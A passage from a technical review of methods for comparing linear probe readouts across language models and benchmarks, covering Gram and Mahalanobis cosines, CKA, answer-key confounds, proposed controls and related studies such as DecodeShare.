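| Projected questions, *PP*ᵀ | *n* × *n* | yes | only with a common question set | about *k*/(*n* − 1) |
| Centred weight vectors of the four options | 4 × 4 | yes | yes | close to 1 |
| Subspace basis, *UU*ᵀ | *d* × *d* | no | yes, within one model | *k*/*d* |

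The 4 × 4 matrix does not fit the reported baseline, because four random weight vectors of equal length produce nearly the same matrix after centring, whatever their directions. Two unrelated probes would therefore appear almost identical. The cosine between *UU*ᵀ and *VV*ᵀ is the normalised overlap, and its baseline of 0.0007 is about the same size as the reported one. The baseline for projected questions, 0.001, is also about that size, so the baseline alone does not identify which matrix the paper used.

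The choice affects both of their main claims. Researchers cannot use *UU*ᵀ to compare models of different widths, and it would be hard to interpret even for models of the same width. Projected questions solve that problem but are unreliable when the benchmarks differ. If a researcher paired the questions of two benchmarks arbitrarily, the cosine would fall to roughly its random baseline even if both probes used the same subspace. The claim that benchmarks are nearly orthogonal therefore requires either a common set of questions or a metric that doesn't use questions.

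### Weighting directions by the data

Principal angles and the normalised overlap treat all directions in the hidden state equally. But a large weight has little effect on a probe's output if the hidden states hardly vary along that direction. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account. For two probe directions *u* and *v*, it is

```
uᵀΣv / ( √(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv) )
```

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states on the test data. The value equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Leaving out Σ gives the ordinary cosine.

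Ordinary cosine and Mahalanobis cosine can disagree sharply. For example, hidden states might have three independent features, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with 0.1. One probe has weights (1, 10, 0) and the other has (1, 0, 10). The weights are almost orthogonal, with an ordinary cosine of 1/101 (89.4 degrees), but their Mahalanobis cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. If the features are normally distributed and both probes have their threshold at the average, they classify about 95% of examples the same way. Conversely, the weights (1, 10, 0) and (−1, 10, 0) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of −0.98.

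Near-orthogonal weights are weak evidence that two benchmarks have different readouts because, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues point out, noise in thousands of low-variance dimensions can hide real agreement. They trained probes on one dataset of true and false statements or of honest and deceptive answers, measured their AUC on another, and compared it with the similarity between the two datasets' probes. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

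Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the comparison with other models and tasks:

| Model and data | R² with Mahalanobis cosine | R² with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
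| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The ordinary cosine was almost useless for predicting transfer on the general language benchmarks, the closest case to the comparison between MMLU and MedQA. Adjusting for the variance of each coordinate separately did not help either (R² = 0.002), so the measure must also account for correlations between coordinates.

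They also explain why the relationship between AUC and Mahalanobis cosine similarity is nearly linear. Let *s* be the difference between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the scores are normally distributed and the classes are balanced, the AUC is Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²). At *s* = 1 these formulas give an AUC of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.45, and at *s* = 2 they give 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as *s* grows, and the flattening largely cancels out when one is plotted against the other.

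The relationship weakens under some conditions common in this field. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference direction was the line between the two class averages instead of a trained probe. Unequal classes change the slope, which would affect correctness probes on four-option questions, where only one answer in four is correct. The method also covers only two-class probes, so a letter probe's three-dimensional subspace would need an extension that nobody has tested. Because the reference probe requires labelled data from the second dataset, a researcher who can calculate the similarity can also test the first probe directly on that dataset.

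### Testing a probe on other data and other models

Within one model, the direct test is to train a probe on one benchmark, freeze it and measure its accuracy on another. This preserves information that the geometric measures lose. The normalised overlap squares the cosines, so it cannot distinguish a probe that agrees with another from one that ranks every answer the opposite way. In experiments on Llama 3.3 70B by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, a probe trained on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that part of the probe's direction was relevant but reversed.

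*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) describes the same test between models, in which a probe trained on one model is applied unchanged to the other's states. This test only makes sense if the two models have the same width and compatible coordinates. Otherwise, the researcher has to align them first.

Lee and Kondor identify which probes can be carried over under such an alignment. A family of probes is coordinate-stable if, after any invertible linear change of the hidden states and any constant shift, the family still contains a probe that gives every example the same score as before. Linear probes with a constant term have this property. In the four-question table, a probe with weights (3, 1) gives question 1 a score of 6 in Model X, and weights (6, 0.5) give it the same score in Model Z. Training with an L2 penalty may still find a different probe in Z, because the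 penalty's effect depends on the scale of the hidden states. Probes restricted to certain coordinates are not coordinate-stable, because a change of coordinates can spread the same information across all coordinates.

Lee and Kondor then moved probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. They kept only the directions that a set of 11 Qwen probes could read, which they call the probe-visible quotient. To align the models, they fitted a linear map on hidden states from both models for the same unlabelled texts. They used Mistral's labels only for the final evaluation. The sentiment probe had an AUC of 0.972 in Mistral, compared with 0.975 in Qwen. The AUC of the probe for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. In a control model with random weights, AUC was between 0.51 and 0.63.

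A fitted map can make transfer look more specific than it is. Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of the set of concepts that defined the visible directions. A probe for this concept reached 0.677 in Mistral when they aligned only those directions, and 0.929 when they aligned whole hidden states. Probes for concepts in the set did equally well either way. Success after aligning whole hidden states therefore shows that the second model's hidden states contain the first probe's scores in linear form, but an answer-key probe trained on the second model might still use different directions.

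An orthogonal map is stricter because it can rotate the states but not stretch them. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used orthogonal maps to move probes between video-language models. The probes predicted whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer. The study fitted each map on half of the videos, using states reduced to a chosen number of dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the median score was 0.713, compared with 0.496 for a random rotation and 0.501 for maps fitted after shuffling the matching between videos. With four dimensions, the median was 0.514, barely above chance. Because the map also captures structure that the models share in general, the study claims only that the readout is not specific to one model.

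## Whether different models share a readout on the same benchmark

Kim and Lee compared readout subspaces in 50 language models from six architecture families on three benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval, which draws its questions from admission and qualification exams. On the same benchmark, even models with unrelated architectures had strongly aligned subspaces. The Gram cosine reached 0.87, compared with a random baseline of about 0.001. They conclude that the geometry of the readout depends on the benchmark, not the model.

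### Fifty models in six families

The 50 models also differ in what their developers did after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people are likely to prefer;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers;
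- model merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them.

These variants help show whether later training changes the readout, but they are weaker evidence that separate models converge, because models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and if the six families were about equal in size, roughly 184 of them would be within a family.

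*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) grouped hidden states into clusters that represent concepts, and found strong alignment between Qwen models of different sizes but weak alignment across families. It also compared successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented model. The largest change came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, while later preference training left the early layers largely unchanged. A good test of Kim and Lee's claim therefore needs pairs of models from different families.

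The figure of 0.87 is a maximum, but chance can't explain it. With three dimensions and 3,000 questions, the highest of all 3,675 comparisons (1,225 on each of three benchmarks) would be below 0.01 if the subspaces were unrelated. However, a maximum is weak evidence about the typical pair. The average could be 0.8 or 0.3, and these would support very different conclusions. The average for unrelated families, its spread, and the rule for choosing layers would all be more informative.

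### What the answer key alone can produce

Both probes in a comparison learn the same answer key. This alone can make their readouts look alike when the Gram cosine compares projected questions, which is the version that works for models of different widths. Park and colleagues use a similar measure within one model and explain that it shows whether two subspaces order and separate the same examples in the same way. Training two probes on the same answer key should make their subspaces do this.

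Suppose a letter probe in each model separates the four answers perfectly, and the projected hidden states form four tight clusters, one per letter, with equal numbers of questions and equal distances between clusters. In three dimensions, the cluster centres are then the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If each centre is at distance 1 from the overall average, the four vectors from the average to the centres add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is 4 + 12*c*, where *c* is the dot product of any two different vectors. This must equal zero, so *c* = −1/3.

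An entry in the Gram matrix is therefore 1 if two questions have the same correct letter and −1/3 if they do not. For four questions whose answers are B, A, B and D, the entries are:

```
        B      A      B      D
B       1    −1/3     1    −1/3
A     −1/3     1    −1/3   −1/3
B       1    −1/3     1    −1/3
D     −1/3   −1/3   −1/3     1
```

These numbers depend only on the key, so any two models that meet the conditions have a Gram cosine of 1, whatever their internal workings. Random vectors could even replace one of the models. If each of 1,000 questions is assigned 4,096 random numbers, a linear probe can fit the key perfectly on those questions, and its readout could then closely match that of a real language model. Unequal distances between clusters do not prevent this if the researcher whitens the projected states, because whitening makes any four tight clusters of equal size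 equally spaced.

Correctness probes have the same problem. They give one direction per model, so the Gram cosine is the squared correlation between the two probes' scores. This cosine is 1 if both probes separate correct and incorrect answers into two tight clusters.

The effect is much smaller when the probes make mistakes. Suppose each probe still places every question exactly at one of the four corners, but sometimes at the wrong one. If the two probes pick the same letter on a share *m* of the questions, and no letter is favoured, the Gram cosine is

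((4*m* − 1) / 3)²

The next table assumes that the two probes are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently, and spread them evenly over the three wrong letters.

| Accuracy of each probe | Questions where the probes agree | Gram cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 52% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.56 |
| 97.5% | 95% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

At 70% accuracy, the shared answer key would produce a Gram cosine of only 0.13. To reach 0.87 in this simplified setting, the probes would have to agree on about 95% of the questions, including most of those they get wrong. That would be evidence that the models share something beyond the answer key, although it might only be a tendency to choose the same plausible wrong options. Real hidden states also vary within each cluster, which can raise the cosine if the variation is similar in both models and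 lowers it if the variation is unrelated.

The shared-label argument therefore depends on which questions the Gram matrix includes. On the training questions, where a probe can fit almost any labels, the shared answer key alone can bring the cosine close to 1. On held-out questions, the probe's accuracy limits how much the key can raise the cosine. If Kim and Lee calculated their metric from something other than labelled examples, such as probe weights, the argument does not apply.

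A low random baseline does not resolve the objection either. Pairing the questions at random gives an expected Gram cosine of only 3/(*n* − 1), or about 0.003 for 1,000 questions, but it also scrambles the answer key. Two probes may therefore score far above 0.003 just because they had the same labels.

### Controls for the shared key

A better baseline would shuffle questions only among those with the same correct letter. Each question in model X would then be paired with a different question in model Y that has the same answer. If the answer key explains all of the similarity, this shuffle will leave the Gram cosine almost unchanged. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make the general point in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that grouped data need shuffles that preserve the grouping.

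Researchers could also compare the models within each answer class, where the answer key is constant and so cannot contribute to the similarity. For each answer letter, they would take all held-out questions with that answer, subtract each model's average projected state for those questions, and calculate the Gram cosine on what remains.

To test the probe itself, the researcher shuffles the answer key once and repeats the whole extraction on both models with the same shuffled key. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the right answers, so a high Gram cosine on the training questions would be an effect of the shared labels. On held-out questions, similarity would measure how alike the models are in general, because two models that represent similar texts in similar ways will tend to extend the same random labels to new questions in the same way.

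The last control repeats the procedure with one language model replaced by something that cannot answer the questions, such as word counts or the average of fixed word vectors.

| Control | Result if the key explains the similarity | Result if the models share more |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle questions within each answer letter | hardly any change | clear fall |
| Compare only questions with the same answer | close to chance | well above chance |
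| Same scrambled key for both models, training questions | as high as with the real key | lower than with the real key |
| Text-only embeddings in place of one model | about as high as between two models | clearly lower |

Comparable studies already use several of these controls. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) trained probes for geometric relations in technical sketches and compared them with probes trained on permuted labels, probes on untrained models of the same architecture, and classifiers that received the sketch measurements directly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) applied the text-only control to whole hidden states. At matching depths, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, but it was substantially lower when the surrounding text was scrambled or when the comparison used Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of fixed word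 vectors. Word statistics alone therefore do not explain the general similarity between language models, but the experiment did not involve an answer key.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The idea that different models develop similar hidden states is older than readout analysis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more data and tasks. It argued that images and texts are different projections of the same world, so a vision model and a language model should come to represent that world in similar ways.

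Huh and colleagues described each model by the dot products between its representations of different items (the Gram matrix). To compare two models, they found each item's nearest neighbours in both and counted how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. They then paired Wikipedia images with their captions and compared vision models with language models. Better language models were more similar to vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that score reflects strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment.

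They suggest several causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They expect the argument to hold only for systems that do well on many tasks, since a system built for a single purpose may rely on shortcuts. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* tested part of this reasoning in a small artificial world of 5,075 city coordinates. Transformers trained on different geometric tasks developed different representations of the same cities, but training each model on several tasks made the representations more alike, even between models that had no tasks in common.

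If the hypothesis is right, similar readouts are to be expected, because two models that place the same questions in similar positions should give similar probes for almost any set of labels, including labels unrelated to correctness. However, the evidence for the hypothesis has weakened in one respect. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models, and found that two things inflated the similarity scores. Wider models look more alike by chance when there are few examples, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score.

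Their correction shuffles the matching between images and texts many times, finds the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and treats it as zero. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the maximum in each shuffle too. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed at about 0.85. The more capable models were more similar in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place items.

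The width problem hardly affects a three-dimensional readout, whose chance level is only 3/(*n* − 1). The result still matters for Kim and Lee because the Gram cosine, like CKA, is a global measure. A high value in a small subspace doesn't show that models are converging as a whole, and models could agree on neighbours but still have a modest Gram cosine.

Other tests gave mixed results. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models that were each trained on a single language, using translations of the same sentences. Across 36 language pairs, last-layer CKA averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched. The better models were also more alike, as Huh and colleagues would expect. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, compared models with one to three billion parameters, using a version of CKA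 corrected for sample size. Similarity across families averaged between 0.05 and 0.1 and peaked at about 0.2, far below the 0.83 or more that *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* found on film reviews. The three tests used different texts, models and corrections, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of how similar language models are.

Researchers also disagree about what such similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation comes from the model and the input data together, so properties of the models are unlikely to explain all of the alignment. This applies to benchmarks because every model receives the same questions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, researchers can't rule out that some of the alignment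 is spurious correlation. It recommends studying how models use their representations in a task.

### Similarity before and after the decision

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the similarity of models' hidden states with the models' performance. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). They saved the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer and calculated linear CKA on whole hidden states. Most results are averages over the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models. The two largest models served as a check on scale.

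Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode their inputs similarly but produce their outputs differently.

Several other studies also find that the last layers are less alike, though the size of the drop varies:

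- Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, matched features between Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. On a scale up to 1, similarity peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers and averaged about 0.37 at the last layer they tested.
- *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* found only a modest drop near the end.
- Usama and Chang themselves give a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, and do not explain how this fits with 0.274.

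Their dividing point is also an indirect marker of the decision. A probe may predict whether a model will be right by detecting that the question is easy, before the model has settled on an answer. The mathematics problems take several steps, so the model may do much of the work after the prompt has ended.

Overall, the models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Pairs of models were most alike on questions that both got wrong (0.959) and less alike on questions that both got right (0.897). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes hidden states less specific to each model. They found the expected correlation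 in all six models they checked, but did not test the cause by intervention.

Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. The transformer design seems to make hidden states similar when the inputs are the same, and training then makes them less similar. These CKA values are raw, so the width of the hidden states may have inflated them in the way Gröger and colleagues describe. A second measure, based on nearest neighbours, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Kim and Lee's result therefore also needs a comparison with readouts from untrained models, which a random baseline of 0.001 does not provide.

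None of this directly contradicts a shared readout. Three directions out of several thousand contribute little to the CKA of a whole hidden state, so two models could diverge after the decision and still agree along those three. Two models could also have similar hidden states overall but differ along those directions. Xu warns that comparing representations by distance can miss differences that change the prediction.

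### Transferring and removing correctness information

Usama and Chang's next experiment tests for a shared readout more directly. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model to predict that model's success. The average accuracy was 66%. Probes with permuted labels reached 55%, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the probe gained only about three points. The paper doesn't explain how a probe trained on one model can be applied to another whose hidden states have a different width.

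Even this small gain could come partly from patterns in the labels. Models tend to fail on the same difficult problems, and average success may differ between the four sources. A probe that detects difficulty, or distinguishes mathematics from science, could therefore transfer between models that share no representation of the correct answer.

They then tested whether the models use this information by removing the directions that each model's probe relied on and counting how many answers changed. Only 1.5% did. The test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If every model attempted all five, 1.5% is about one changed answer out of 70.

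A wider test used problems that at least ten models had solved, keeping only those the tested model had itself answered correctly, which left 60 to 100 problems per model. Removing the directions changed an average of 5.5% of answers across eight models, ranging from 3% to 7%. Switching off single attention heads changed up to 63.3% of answers in the smallest Qwen model, but this disrupts the model in general and does not isolate correctness.

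Usama and Chang call the shared correctness information "epiphenomenal", meaning present but with little effect on the answer. The evidence for this is limited. They do not report the effect of removing the same number of random directions, so the 5.5% has no baseline. Their probe also predicts whether the model will succeed, while Kim and Lee's probes predict which answer is correct. A model could represent a question as easy along one direction and choose option B along another, in which case removing the first direction would not change the choice.

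### Comparing differences instead of whole states

Whole hidden states contain the topic, wording and format of a prompt as well as the property of interest. *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures* (Gao, 2026) removes much of the topic, wording and format by subtracting each example's hidden states in one condition from those in a contrasting condition. The method then calculates CKA between models on these differences and requires no training.

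This measure detected concept-specific alignment that ordinary CKA could not. The result was statistically significant for five of six concept domains (*p* ≤ 0.017), while the sixth, safety, showed only a trend (*p* = 0.08). Two of the six, code versus ordinary language and reasoning versus recall, did not depend on special instructions in the prompt. Gemma was an outlier among the architectures. Alignment may strengthen with scale, based on one pair of 70-billion-parameter models, but Gao notes that this needs replication.

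Transfer between architectures was nearly perfect even though geometric alignment was only moderate. This is possible because stretching a model's coordinates can lower CKA without preventing a linear probe from working after a suitable linear map. Kim and Lee's high values would therefore be a stronger finding than successful transfer, if they remain high under the controls.

The same subtraction could solve much of the answer-key problem. For each benchmark question, a researcher could subtract the hidden state after an incorrect answer from the hidden state after the correct one. Every row would then have the same label, correct minus incorrect, and centring would remove whatever all the rows share. Any remaining similarity would have to come from how the two models represent individual questions and their answers, although the wording of the answer options could still contribute.

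## Whether different benchmarks share a readout in the same model

Kim and Lee also found that, within one model, the readout subspaces for MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval were nearly orthogonal. Subspaces partly overlapped for benchmarks with similar cognitive demands, but not for those that need qualitatively different reasoning. The paper's abstract gives no figure for the partial overlap. In three dimensions, a normalised overlap of 0.25 would correspond to angles of about 60 degrees, and 0.05 to about 77 degrees.

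Three benchmarks form only three pairs, which is very few for a claim about degrees of overlap. MMLU and MedQA are the pair most likely to overlap strongly, since both include medical licensing questions. But this pair would have the highest overlap one time in three even if similarity of demands had no effect. Testing 50 models adds limited evidence because all of them received the same three benchmarks, so an accidental resemblance between two benchmarks could appear in every model.

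MMLU offers a better test because all its subjects use one format. A researcher could train one probe on its medical subjects, another on its law subjects, and a third on MedQA. The medical probe should be closer to the MedQA probe if cognitive demands determine the readout, and closer to the law probe if format and question style do. Many MMLU subjects have only a few hundred questions, so the researcher would have to pool related subjects to keep the probes from fitting noise.

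### Benchmarks as "structural constraints"

Kim and Lee conclude that benchmarks are "active structural constraints that selectively activate specific regions of representation space". Near-orthogonality supports some of the premises behind this conclusion better than others.

It assumes that the separation is real and not an effect of noisy probe weights. If each fitted direction had a cosine of only 0.4 with the true one, and the errors were unrelated, two probes for the same benchmark would have a cosine of about 0.16 with each other, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. The alignment of 0.87 between models seems to rule this out, since noisy readouts should not agree that closely. But this holds only if both results use the same measure, because comparing probe weights directly can be much more sensitive to noise than comparing the questions' projections onto them. Measuring the angle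 between probes fitted to two halves of the same benchmark would show whether noise explains the separation.

A benchmark combines a topic, a writing style, an option format and an answer key. Any of these could change the readout, which also complicates the conclusion that the benchmark determines the geometry. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), a probe on matched prompts identified the benchmark nearly as well as a probe on hidden states. Differences between benchmarks inside a model may therefore reflect little more than differences in their text.

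Finding different readout subspaces for two benchmarks does not show that the benchmarks "activate" different regions of the model's hidden space. The hidden states for MMLU questions might vary as much along MedQA's readout as those for MedQA questions do, even if that variation is unrelated to which answer is right. Both benchmarks would then activate that region equally. Researchers could check this by measuring the variance of each benchmark's hidden states along the other's readout.

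The word "constraint" has a similar problem. The models are frozen, so the benchmark cannot change their representations. It supplies the inputs and labels, and the labels constrain the probe. To show that a task constrains a model's geometry, a researcher would have to change the model's training tasks and observe the effect on its hidden states.

The remaining, narrower claim is that the linear directions that best separate right answers from wrong ones differ between benchmarks. Several other studies have found structure shared by many tasks, which at first seems to contradict this claim.

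### A subspace common to many tasks

*DecodeShare* looks for structure shared across benchmarks while the model is producing its answer. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). The study recorded hidden states during decoding for ten core benchmarks covering arithmetic, common sense, science and logic, with 128 prompts from each. The main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B-Instruct.

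To find the shared subspace, the method follows these steps at one layer:

1. Subtract each task's average hidden state, so that differences between tasks do not count.
2. Pool the states from all tasks and find their principal components.
3. For each task, calculate what share of its variance lies along each component.
4. Keep the components that hold at least 0.1% of the variance in every task.

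The resulting subspace takes up only a few percent of the model's width. When the study scrambled the data within each task, almost no component passed the same test, so chance does not explain the result.

It then removed the subspace during decoding only and measured whether the model still gave the correct option the highest probability. These are the results at layer 10 for a 48-dimensional subspace, with the score for guessing added:

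| Benchmark | Guessing | Unchanged model | Shared subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 53.3% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 51.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 51.2% | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| QASC | 12.5% | 48.9% | 13.7% | 49.5% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 69.1% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| StrategyQA | 50% | 49.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |

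Removing the subspace reduced the model's performance to about chance on every benchmark where it had been above chance. When the study estimated the subspace from the other benchmarks and tested on the one left out, removal still reduced performance far more than the controls did.

A random subspace is a weak control because the shared subspace holds much more of the hidden state's total size. The study therefore added controls that removed as much of the hidden state as removing the shared subspace did. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, matching a full removal took 1,843 directions from outside the shared set. Removing the shared subspace cut CommonsenseQA accuracy from 51.7% to 21.7%, whereas removing the 1,843 other directions left it at 54.0%. Another control used the same number of directions as the shared subspace but scaled up the change, and accuracy was 47.8%. At 1.5 times full strength, this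 control did almost as much damage as removing the shared subspace (24.0% against 21.0%). The shared directions therefore matter more than others at the strength of an ordinary removal, but a large enough change in other directions also lowers accuracy sharply.

### What the shared subspace contains

The study also put the removed component back to see whether the correct answers returned. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the removal had turned 449 correct answers into wrong ones. Restoring the component at a single decoding step recovered 85.7% of them, compared with 5.3% for a random subspace of the same size. The random control recovered much more, 49.8%, at the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Restoring the component at every step necessarily recovered all the answers in every model, because it recreates the original run.

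A further experiment on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions, gives the best clue to what the subspace holds. Instead of restoring a question's own component, the study inserted the component from a different question, in some runs from a different task. This corrected wrong answers about as often, so the component cannot be what specifies which option is correct.

The shared subspace therefore seems necessary for the model to answer at all. It might carry a nearly constant signal that later layers depend on. The method finds the subspace from centred states but removes the uncentred state's whole projection onto it, including the average. Replacing the projection with its average over many questions, instead of with zero, would show how much of the damage comes from losing that average. If accuracy stayed high, the differences between questions within the subspace would matter little.

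Other results are consistent with this. In Llama-2-7B, the study divided a 32-dimensional shared subspace into a 3-dimensional "readout slice", which is distinct from the weights of an answer-key probe, and a 29-dimensional core. Removing the slice changed accuracy from 44.1% to 44.9%, while removing the core lowered it to 27.3%. Probes on the core detected digits, equation symbols and the markers of a reasoning step much better than probes on the slice, but the core also had nearly ten times as many dimensions. At layer 28, the shared directions aligned more with newlines and with words that introduce an answer than other directions did.

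All of this could be true even if two benchmarks separated right answers from wrong ones along different directions. *DecodeShare* selects directions along which all tasks vary, without using an answer key.

Whether the hidden states come from the prompt or from decoding may also matter. When the study estimated the subspace from the last token of the prompt, removing it during decoding changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Many answer-key probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which may not contain the shared subspace.

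*DecodeShare* offers one comparison with Kim and Lee's graded overlap, where tasks with similar demands shared more structure in only one category. Pairs of mathematical reasoning tasks shared noticeably more than mixed pairs, which combine tasks from different categories, but pairs within the other broad categories shared about as much as mixed pairs.

### The same content in different forms

Two benchmarks usually differ in both content and form, and either difference could make their readouts differ. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, kept the content fixed and varied the form. They wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and the greatest common divisor, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. With three examples of each concept in each form, they had 324 texts. They ran the texts through five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters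 and saved the hidden state at the last token.

In the full hidden states, the distances between texts correlated more strongly with whether their forms differed (0.43 to 0.53) than with whether their concepts differed (0.10 to 0.20). Yuan and Su then averaged the hidden states for each concept over all its forms and examples, and took the ten main directions along which these 18 averages varied. Within this subspace, the correlation with concept rose to 0.32 to 0.37, and the correlation with form fell below 0.02 in three of the models. They also trained classifiers to identify the concept in one form and tested them on another. Accuracy was 53% to 72% within the subspace and 33% to 60% in the full hidden state, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

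The concepts therefore have a common representation that survives a change of form, in ten dimensions out of 1,600 to 4,096.

Yuan and Su's causal evidence is weaker. They replaced a text's component in the ten-dimensional subspace with the component from the same concept in another form, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. The overlap was 90% to 96%, compared with 60% to 74% when they replaced the ten directions of greatest variance and 44% to 56% when they replaced the whole state. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. A high overlap means the replacement barely disturbed the model, which would also happen if the model hardly used those directions. Removing the subspace did change the output, but in every model the change was smaller than when they removed five directions for form.

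This subspace also differs from a benchmark readout because every text in the data pairs a piece of reasoning with a correct conclusion. The subspace can show that a text is about modus ponens, but without wrong answers, it cannot show whether the model separates right answers from wrong ones in the same way across forms.

Changing the answer format alone can produce nearly orthogonal directions. A function vector is built from the outputs of certain attention heads and represents a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Adding it to the hidden state can make the model perform the task without the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal, even though they drove the model's performance.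 The paper's "concept vectors", built from a different selection of heads, were more stable across formats.

This result is a reason for caution about Kim and Lee's interpretation. If one concept in two formats can give orthogonal directions, orthogonal readouts don't by themselves show that two benchmarks require different reasoning. The result also shows how a model can have a common representation alongside format-specific ones. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies another shared component, a set of attention heads whose outputs literally describe the task. Different prompting styles activate the same heads, which then trigger the model's answer, and how strongly the heads activate helps explain why some prompts work better than others.

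### One map with orthogonal readouts

Two benchmarks can rely on a common structure in a model and still have orthogonal readouts. Suppose a model represents each city's position along two axes, longitude and latitude. One benchmark has questions about whether a city lies east of Greenwich, and another has questions about whether a city lies north of the equator.

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
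|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the city east of Greenwich? | Is the city north of the equator? |
| What the model needs | the map | the map |
| Readout direction | longitude axis | latitude axis |

The two benchmarks' readouts are at right angles, but both benchmarks depend on the same map, so damage to the map would lower both scores. Kim and Lee's method would detect that the readouts are at right angles, but not that the benchmarks share a map.

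Readouts can be orthogonal even if they lie entirely inside a small shared subspace. The 48-dimensional subspace in *DecodeShare* has room for 16 mutually orthogonal three-dimensional readouts. Two random three-dimensional readouts within it would have an expected overlap of 3/48, or 0.0625, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. An overlap close to 0.001 would suggest that the readouts lie mostly outside such a subspace, or that something makes them more nearly orthogonal than chance would.

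Near-orthogonal readouts can also have a direction in common that no single pair reveals. Imagine that each benchmark's correctness direction is a mixture of one common direction and a part unique to that benchmark, and that any two benchmarks have a cosine of 0.1. They look almost unrelated, at 84 degrees. Averaging the directions from several benchmarks makes the unique parts cancel, while the common part stays:

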